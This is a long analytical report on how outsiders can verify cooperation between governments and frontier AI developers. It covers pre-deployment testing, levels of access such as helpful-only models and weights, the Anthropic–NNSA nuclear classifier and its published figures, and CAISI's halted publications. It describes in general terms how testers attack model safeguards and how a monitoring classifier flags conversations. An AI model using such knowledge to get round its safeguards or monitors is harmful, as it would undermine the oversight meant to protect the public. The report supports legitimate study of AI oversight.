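# How far outsiders can verify cooperation between governments and frontier AI developers

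## What governments and AI developers do together, and what outsiders can know

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several of them have worked with governments that want to know what new models can do, particularly whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States uses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026), but it was called CAISI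 during most of the events relevant to this subject.

Much of this cooperation happens out of public view. National security law keeps some of it secret, commercial confidentiality hides more, and some documents are withheld only because an official chose not to publish them. Outsiders (reporters, researchers, most legislators, the people who use the models) have to piece together what they can from announcements, company reports, lawsuits and leaks.

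### The forms of cooperation

The best-known form of cooperation is pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or other outside party examines a model before its release. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI.

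The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, describes what such a test involves. Staff put large sets of questions to the model and use another model to grade the answers. They also test it as an agent, for instance by asking it to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists try to get dangerous help out of it, and some studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Because a release is often close, the institute designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives.

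A second form of cooperation is sharing threat information. To judge whether a model's skill could lead to real harm, testers need to know how an attack would proceed and who might attempt it, and governments keep much of this knowledge secret. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, which gives feedback on its evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and are also meant to give the government a clear picture of what the models can do.

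Governments and developers also work together on safeguards, the training and filters that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers attack the safeguards and tell the developer which attacks worked, so that the developer can repair the safeguards.

Developers also report vulnerabilities. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first.

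Finally, governments and developers consult on when to release a model or a discovery, to whom, and with what explanation. In the cryptography case, the companies acknowledged "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Consultation can become pressure. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research.

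### Participation, access, findings and effect

The extent of this cooperation can mean any of four things: who takes part, how much access the government gets, what it finds, and what changes as a result. Evidence about one is usually poor evidence about the others. For example, a company can sign an agreement but give the government very little access, or go ahead with a release unchanged after the government finds something alarming.

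NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations shows that developers participate, and it is too many for the arrangement to be purely ceremonial. On access, the announcement says only that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, without giving a rate. It includes no findings about any particular model. It mentions voluntary product improvements as an effect of the work, but only in general terms and without an example that anyone could check.

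Both companies named themselves in the cryptography statement, so their participation is clear. They disclosed that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them, but they did not disclose which algorithms have the flaws. The finding has affected at least the companies' own plans, since both moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Outsiders do not know what access the government had to the models that made the discovery.

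### Levels of access

Access deserves the closest look of the four, because the value of a test depends on it.

At the lowest level of access, the tester can only type prompts and read the model's answers. If the tester asks for help with a pathogen and the model refuses, the refusal is evidence about the safeguard, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Anyone who later gets around the safeguard will have access to whatever knowledge the model has. Evaluators call a missed danger of this kind a false negative.

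At the next level, the developer removes that ambiguity by supplying a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse, or by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers. The AI Security Institute regards this as essential. It asks for the helpful-only version alongside the public one, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning gives testers a better idea of the most that a determined user could get out of the model.

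Access to internal documents is separate from access to the model, so a tester may have these documents but only ordinary use of the model. They include descriptions of the training data, the developer's own test results and its list of known weaknesses. With them, a tester can tell whether an odd result comes from the model or from the test. The amount testers receive varies widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a case of very limited access, in which OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but this assurance did not give METR access to those results.

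The last kind of access is to the model weights, the numbers set during training, which make up the model together with the program that runs them. A tester with full access to the weights can watch the internal activity behind an answer and alter it. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting alone had missed. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Even partial access carries some risk, because a tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can learn details of its size and design.

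The standard terms for access are "black-box" (inputs and outputs only), "grey-box" (some view of the internals) and "white-box" (full view), but researchers apply them differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual safeguards, as black-box because the tester still sees only outputs. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead group it with documents and source code as "outside-the-box" access. A report that a government had black-box access may therefore leave unclear whether the safeguards were on, which is what readers most want to know. Hurel and colleagues conclude that there is no common framework for describing access and no settled meaning of "sufficient access". Google supported their work, which excludes government regulators from its scope, but researchers who want developers to open up much further agree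 with them on this point.

Time also limits what testers can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the tiers of testing that UK AISI set out in its first year, automated tests take a few days, or a week or two with quality checks and reporting, and full work by human experts can take several weeks. On that schedule, a week is enough for the automated tests and little else, although the institute's tools may well have become faster since. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

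"The government tested it" can mean a few days of automated questions to a model with all its safeguards on, or a month in which experts with security clearances attack an unrestricted version with access to the developer's own results. Only the second kind of test would justify much confidence in a finding that the model is safe.

### Four grounds for secrecy

Classification is the strongest reason outsiders so seldom learn which of the two it was. A government classifies information by formally marking it as harmful to national security if disclosed, and only people with clearance may see it. Company staff who hold clearances must keep it secret, just as officials must. Obvious candidates for classification include a test result showing how a model could help with a weapon and the threat information used in the test.

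Commercial confidentiality protects a developer's trade secrets, which include an unreleased model, its release date and the methods that produced it. UK AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists and shares information on a need-to-know basis. It gives a separate code name to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. The institute also protects its tests from developers, who could prepare for the questions if they knew them. It wants guarantees that developers will not log the tests, and it does not tell them its full methods.

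Governments also claim a privilege for internal advice. They argue that officials will not write frank drafts and recommendations if they expect them to become public. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records, exempts such material.

An unclassified document can also go unpublished simply because no rule requires its release. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, the administration had also declined to produce key documents about the framework after a FOIA lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

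The grounds for withholding information differ in who can lift them, so silence can mean different things. A developer may publish its own trade secrets, but it cannot declassify anything. The privilege for internal advice belongs to the government and does not by itself stop a company from describing its side of a meeting, so a company that stays silent about something only that privilege covers is choosing to. Often, though, outsiders cannot tell which ground applies. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries. Their statement is compatible with ordinary caution by researchers who have found a dangerous flaw, a condition agreed with the government, or classification.

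### Shallow and deep secrets

Outsiders sometimes know that a secret exists without knowing what it contains. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), uses the example of an agency that holds photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows that the agency is withholding photographs but not what they show, and a deep secret if nobody outside the agency suspects that they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the terms in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied them to the state in 1996.

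People can respond to a shallow secret by requesting the document, suing for it, or asking a minister why it is missing. Vigilance doesn't help against a perfectly deep secret, because nothing prompts anyone to ask about it.

Pozen's contribution was to treat the depth of a secret as a matter of degree. He measures it by how many people know the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. A plot known only to intelligence officers is deeper than one that a few government lawyers have also heard about, since lawyers have different duties and may object. Depth also depends on how broadly one describes the secret, a difficulty that Pozen raises but does not claim to solve. Everyone knows that governments test AI models, so hardly any test is a deep secret when described that broadly, but it may be a very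 deep secret that a particular agency tested a particular unreleased model in March and disliked the results.

The cryptography case moved along this scale within days. The companies made their discoveries "in recent months" and reported them promptly, so for some time only a limited circle of company staff and officials knew, and the public had no particular reason to ask. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record. That statement made the secret shallow. It became shallower three days later, when Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in it, but the algorithms, methods and dates remained undisclosed.

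Examples like this one are a biased sample, because outsiders can cite a deep secret only after they learn it exists. Outsiders therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how many remain.

### What silence is worth

If a developer releases a model without mentioning a government review, that is some evidence that no review took place. The strength of this evidence depends on how often developers mention the reviews that do happen. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured.

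If half of 100 releases had a review, the chance that any one of them had a review is 50% before an outsider looks at what the developer said. If developers mention 80% of real reviews and never claim one that did not happen, they will mention 40 of the 50 reviews and omit 10. The releases with no mention of a review are then those 10 plus the 50 that had none. The absence of a mention therefore lowers the chance that a release had a review from 50% to 10 in 60, or about 17%.

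If secrecy rules let developers mention only 30% of real reviews, they mention 15 of the 50, and the other 35 reviewed models go unmentioned, as do the 50 unreviewed ones. The chance that an unmentioned model was reviewed is then 35 in 85, or about 41%, not much below the initial 50%. If the law forbade any mention, silence would leave the chance at 50%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a mention rate *m*, the chance of a review after silence is *p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*). The closer *m* is to zero, the less silence lowers that chance.

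In practice, outsiders do not know *m*, the share of reviews that developers mention. Suppose a rule forbids any mention of half of all reviews, and developers mention 80% of the rest. Then *m* is 40%, and if the chance of a review was 50% beforehand, a developer's silence lowers it to 37.5%. An outsider who applied the 80% rate to all reviews would estimate 17%.

The assumption that developers never invent a review is generous. Without it, a developer's mention of a review is weaker evidence that one took place. If developers falsely claimed a review for 5% of the releases that had none, a mention would establish a real review with about 94% confidence when developers mention 80% of real reviews, but only about 86% when they mention 30%, because true mentions would be rarer and false ones just as common.

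A second source helps if it is free to speak when the first is not. Corroboration therefore requires a source that does not depend on the party that made the claim. If a developer and a government office would each independently mention 30% of real reviews, silence from both lowers the chance that a review took place to about 33%. If one secrecy rule binds both, the second silence adds no information and the chance stays at 41%. Agreement between sources also counts for less when they are not independent. The US government and the two companies coordinated their public response to the cryptography findings, according to *The world is not ending*, a report for Axios by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), and the companies acknowledged consulting on what to disclose. When both sides then said that there was no immediate threat, their agreement was stronger evidence than one statement alone, but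 much weaker than two independent statements would have been.

The reported NSA request to suspend the research is harder to verify because only press reports support it. The agency did not immediately respond when AFP asked about it. An intelligence agency would probably not respond whether or not it had made the request, so its silence is very weak evidence either way. The companies' statement describes their testing of cryptographic abilities in the present tense, which AFP took as an apparent sign that the work continues. This is evidence that any request did not stop the work, but it does not show whether the NSA made one.

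## Nuclear safeguards: cooperation that is secret by law

In April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They tried to get dangerous answers first from Claude 3 Sonnet and then from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that ran until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers worked in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used before. The company did not disclose what they found.

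In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that flags conversations that look like attempts to develop a nuclear weapon. Although Anthropic published a few figures on how well it works, the questions that the NNSA put to Claude, and Claude's answers, remain secret. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, but a separate secrecy law covers nuclear weapons information.

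### Restricted Data

Most US government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the start. Congress set up this category, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the controls of the wartime Manhattan Project. The 1954 Act, as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, defines it as "all information concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

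The definition of Restricted Data covers information regardless of who produced it or whether any official has seen it. Read literally, it means that a physicist who works out the design of a bomb component at home holds a secret as soon as the calculation is done. Such information is usually called "born secret", and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes Restricted Data as the most extreme form of classified information. The category's application to private citizens was already controversial in 1980, when a House committee gave it a chapter in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, next to chapters on secret inventions and cryptography.

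The Energy Department's regulations are narrower than the Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information becomes Restricted Data only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to defence and security, and an official with significant doubt must leave it unclassified. The department presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified, but that basic science, most information about civilian power reactors and the generic effects of nuclear weapons are not.

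Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that a private party produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing and notify the public through the Federal Register. The notice need not give any details, but outsiders can learn from it that a secret exists, which makes the secret "shallow" in Pozen's terms.

These rules do not mention text written by an AI model. If a user at home got Claude to work out a weapon detail, the provision on private information would presumably apply. Answers that NNSA staff get from Claude on a classified system are more likely to count as the government's own information.

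### Why the test stays closed

Suppose a tester asks Claude how a certain weapon component works and gets ten different answers. An Anthropic engineer without a clearance cannot grade them, because the correct answer is not in any textbook. An NNSA physicist can grade them, but telling the engineer that the seventh answer is right would disclose Restricted Data, because the engineer would then know how the component works.

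This holds even if Claude only repeated something from a public website. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* bars people with access from confirming the classification status or technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that appears in the open literature. Its stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the original publication by confirming that the information is correct or secret.

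The test questions have to stay secret for a similar reason. A good question tests a step that would-be bomb makers find difficult, so a list of them would show which steps the government thinks are difficult. The scoring guide contains the answers. A record of Claude's failures would be more dangerous, since it would pair correct weapons information with the prompts that produced it. Security clearances for company staff help only partly, because a cleared employee who learns about a failure cannot describe it to an uncleared colleague who trains the model.

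An overall verdict, such as "Claude 3 Sonnet gave no meaningful help", would reveal nothing about how a weapon works, but the partners did not publish one. One reasonable motive would be that if the NNSA announced every clean result, people would infer from its first silence that a model had failed. But outsiders can't tell whether the partners reasoned this way, whether the verdict is classified, or whether someone simply preferred not to publish it.

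The regulations prohibit officials from classifying nuclear information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment. People with access to information can challenge its classification if they think it improper, and members of the public can propose that the department declassify information. But a proposal must describe the information, which is hard for people to do with test results they have never seen.

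### Indicators and synthetic conversations

After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic needed the list to build a defence, so the NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed the company's team to read it. The public has not seen the list.

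Such indicators describe what a person appears to be seeking, so Anthropic could use them without learning whether any particular answer was correct. Its policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier.

Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check that the classifier worked, but Anthropic did not want to give users' conversations to a national security agency. Instead, it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. This let them test the classifier without Anthropic sharing users' conversations or the NNSA sharing secret information.

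### What the published figures measure

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. Anthropic did not say how many were harmful, but the share can be calculated from its other figures. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were harmful. If all the figures describe the same test, the smallest set that fits has about 316 prompts, of which about 231 were harmful and 85 benign, with 12 misses.

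Zero false positives in only 85 benign prompts could still mean a true false positive rate of a few percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 85. The detection rate is somewhat more certain. The classifier missed 12 of 231 prompts, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, provided that the prompts were a fair sample of what the classifier would face.

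The prompts used to test the nuclear classifier may not have resembled real traffic or been new to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". It also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had not used for that refinement. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the synthetic prompts were used both to train the classifier and to test it. If the training and test prompts overlapped, the detection rate is probably too high.

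Because attempts to develop a weapon are rare, even a low false alarm rate can also make most of the classifier's flags wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10 million conversations are such attempts, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch about 95 of the attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be genuine. A test with 85 benign prompts would almost certainly not detect a false alarm rate that low.

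The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic deployed it. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic also reported that some of its own staff, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts in a routine exercise, and the classifier caught them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the staff were not writing prompts for this classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent. It has also not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because missed attempts are not counted.

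The figures also count all misses equally. The 12 missed prompts could have been vague questions from a curious teenager or the most expert ones in the set.

### Whether the safeguard matters

A more basic gap is that the figures measure only how often the classifier agreed with labels that the NNSA had checked. Whether a filter is needed depends on whether Claude could have given a bomb maker any real help, which the figures don't measure.

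Anthropic says it involved the NNSA because a private company acting alone would find these risks hard to evaluate. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts at the workshops said progress is difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. Developers who lack realistic details of threats struggle to work out how harm would come about, design a test for it, or decide what result should worry them. Some of the knowledge needed to make AI safe in this field therefore exists only inside government. The Forum avoided the problem by studying the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials instead of weapons.

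If that argument is right, a critic without a clearance, such as a university physicist, is no better placed than Anthropic to judge whether Claude's answers were dangerous, and so cannot judge whether the classifier matters. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made a related complaint about an Anthropic model for finding security flaws. She objected that the company gave no false-positive rates and that its restricted release kept experts from validating its claims. Anthropic did publish a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but her point about validation applies more strongly there, because the company could not lawfully open everything to outside experts even if it wanted to.

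The safeguard may not matter much. Claude may have little information about nuclear weapons beyond what a good library holds, in which case the classifier protects very little. And according to the Forum, the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. But that obstacle would not stop a government that already has the material and lacks a design. A capable model might also combine scattered public facts into something that no single document contains, a danger the Forum raises for the layout and weak points of nuclear sites. Outsiders can debate how much knowledge matters compared with material, but they have almost no evidence about what information Claude has.

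The partners reply that qualified people did check. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation, and the NNSA confirmed the labels in the classifier's test. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic marked its own work, but it doesn't help an outsider much. The NNSA helped build the classifier and has an interest in the project's success, so its approval is not independent corroboration.

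### The partnership in 2026

On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The statement did not make clear whether testing Claude for danger counts as using it.

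The order did not immediately end Anthropic's classified work elsewhere in government. In June, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the company and US intelligence agencies had used its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems (NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). This is only slight evidence about the NNSA, because the report did not mention it and the phase-out period had not yet ended.

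Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, lists chemical and biological evaluations in its table of contents but no nuclear ones. Anthropic has never published the NNSA's results, so the omission is only weak evidence that the testing stopped.

Adoption by other developers is also hard to establish. Anthropic offered them its approach through the Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement it. In its January 2026 update, the Forum mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but does not name a developer that has adopted this one. The Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it will release material only after careful expert review, because publications in this area could be hazardous, so other companies could have adopted the classifier without announcing it. OpenAI has a separate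 arrangement with the national laboratories, under which researchers with security clearances review uses of its models and advise on safety in work on nuclear risks (Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*). This arrangement does not establish that OpenAI uses the classifier.

### What outsiders can confirm

Participation is well established up to August 2025. Anthropic described the partnership in detail, and a named NNSA official confirmed the agency's side in 2024. It is unclear whether participation continued after the February 2026 order.

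The public knows which two models the NNSA tested in the pilot, and that it tested them in a top secret environment over many months. Some evaluators get a week or less. The partners have not disclosed whether the testers had a helpful-only version of Claude.

The findings are not public, and outsiders' only evidence about them is the decision to build a classifier. An alarming test result could explain that decision, but a clean result could explain it equally well if the company was preparing for more capable models.

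Outsiders can see part of the effect. Anthropic deployed the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described the classifier as able to block conversations, but Anthropic mentioned only flagging and monitoring them. The difference matters for verification because users would notice a blocked conversation and could compare their experiences, whereas only Anthropic can see a silent flag.

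## The US testing agreements and the halt to published results

The law makes nuclear weapons information secret from the start, but no such rule covers much of what CAISI learns about AI models. CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to its web page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Officials can publish an unclassified result without first declassifying it. CAISI's publications are therefore a fair measure of how much the US government tells outsiders when the law does not require secrecy.

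### The agreements

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI did not say when it renegotiated them, but the plan dates from July 2025, so the new terms must be later. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as "ongoing", under updated memoranda of understanding.

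The nuclear case left open whether the February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's technology also ended government testing of Claude, and that remark helps a little to answer the question. Nearly ten weeks after the order, the Commerce Department still regarded its own testing partnership as active. However, the six-month phase-out had not yet ended, and the Energy Department may have decided differently.

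The announcements describe the cooperation only in general terms: access to models before release, often with reduced safeguards and sometimes in classified settings, and further study afterwards. NIST said in May that evaluators from across the government, who already give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, may also take part in the tests. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore also be giving access to other agencies, which NIST did not name.

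None of the five agreements appears to have been published, so outsiders do not know whether a developer must submit every major model or can choose which ones, how long before release it must submit them, or what the government may do about an alarming result. They also do not know whether a developer can veto publication, or whether the renegotiation changed this.

The Commerce Department removed even the May announcement that same month, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. News sites had already quoted it at length, so the removal hid very little.

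CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives a better idea of the access than the announcements do. It compared a Chinese model with three American ones: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the tests of ability, CAISI ran the American models without their "system-level" safeguards (the filters around the model) but with their "model-level" safeguards, so they were not helpful-only versions and could still refuse as they had been trained to. CAISI may have had fuller access on other occasions, since the May announcement's phrase "reduced or removed safeguards" could cover either arrangement.

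### More than 40 evaluations, five reports

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but CAISI had published far fewer. The figure has caused some confusion. For example, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

NIST's list of the unit's releases includes two joint pre-deployment tests with UK AISI from late 2024, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. NIST published three more reports before the May announcement, all on Chinese models: *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Two further reports on Chinese models came out in July 2026.

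| Published | Model tested | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 (with UK AISI) | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI, China |

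NIST's lists have gaps, so the table may be missing a report. By the table's count, CAISI had published five reports when it announced the total of more than 40, or at most about one in eight.

The published share could be even lower. Directly after describing what the agreements with developers allow, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations". If that total covers only tests under those agreements, it excludes the evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI had published two out of more than 40, or less than 5%. The share could instead be higher if CAISI counts every model as a separate evaluation, because the 2025 DeepSeek report alone would then account for several.

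The table has two American entries and five Chinese ones, and every report since CAISI got its new name and mission in June 2025 is about a Chinese model. The ratio shows a difference in what CAISI publishes, but does not establish that CAISI mostly tests Chinese models. Its total includes unreleased models, and American developers are the ones with agreements to provide them.

One practical reason for the difference is that the Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download them. CAISI got GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it owed Z.ai no confidentiality. American developers share their most capable models with CAISI privately. Politics could also play a part. CAISI's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and a report that a Chinese model lags behind is welcome to an administration that wants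 American AI to dominate. Outsiders can't tell from the count alone how much each reason matters.

Some results for American models do reach the public as points of comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. Outsiders could not easily have produced the American figures, because the public versions of those models have their filters on. But the public learns much less from these scores than it would from a report on the American models, and it does not learn what CAISI told the developers or whether they changed anything.

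### The direction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The article cited "people familiar with the matter" and named one of the officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI would continue testing internally, and the halt was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier and which created a new process for reviewing models before release. The article also said that White House officials were behind the removal of the May announcement.

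The motive for the halt is harder to establish than the halt itself. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the halt to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources also said that some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that some resented what they saw as a new group taking over CAISI's work. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not confirm or explain the halt.

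In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had some authority over the unit when he told it to stop, which complicates the story of a takeover.

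No written order has surfaced. Gizmodo and others repeated the story in June, but they were relying on the Journal, so their reports do not corroborate it. Transformer, which had two sources of its own on CAISI's role, also reported the halt as fact in July. The story is probably true, because the White House could easily have denied it and did not. Its details, such as which reports the direction covered, come from a few anonymous sources.

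### Senator Budd's letter

On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", allow it to publish its research.

He argued that open findings help later researchers and the wider AI testing community. His most specific examples were reports in which CAISI publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He did not mention the lack of reports on American models.

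Neither official appears to have answered Budd in public, and outsiders would not see a private reply. But Budd asked for a change of policy, so CAISI's later conduct matters more than a reply would. Three weeks after he wrote, CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, which is the kind of work he had praised, but the timing alone is weak evidence that his letter had any influence.

Others in Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to a November Associated Press article that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the unit either.

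### Whether publication resumed

CAISI has continued to publish some assessments, so the same article's report that the unit "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI finished that assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, less than six weeks after news of the halt. On July 23 it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute, which it updated on August 12.

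The unit also continued to issue guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on the unit's draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

CAISI resumed publishing model evaluations, but only of Chinese models. Perhaps the direction never covered them, or officials lifted it in part, or each report now needs approval. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this makes it much harder to predict what CAISI will publish next.

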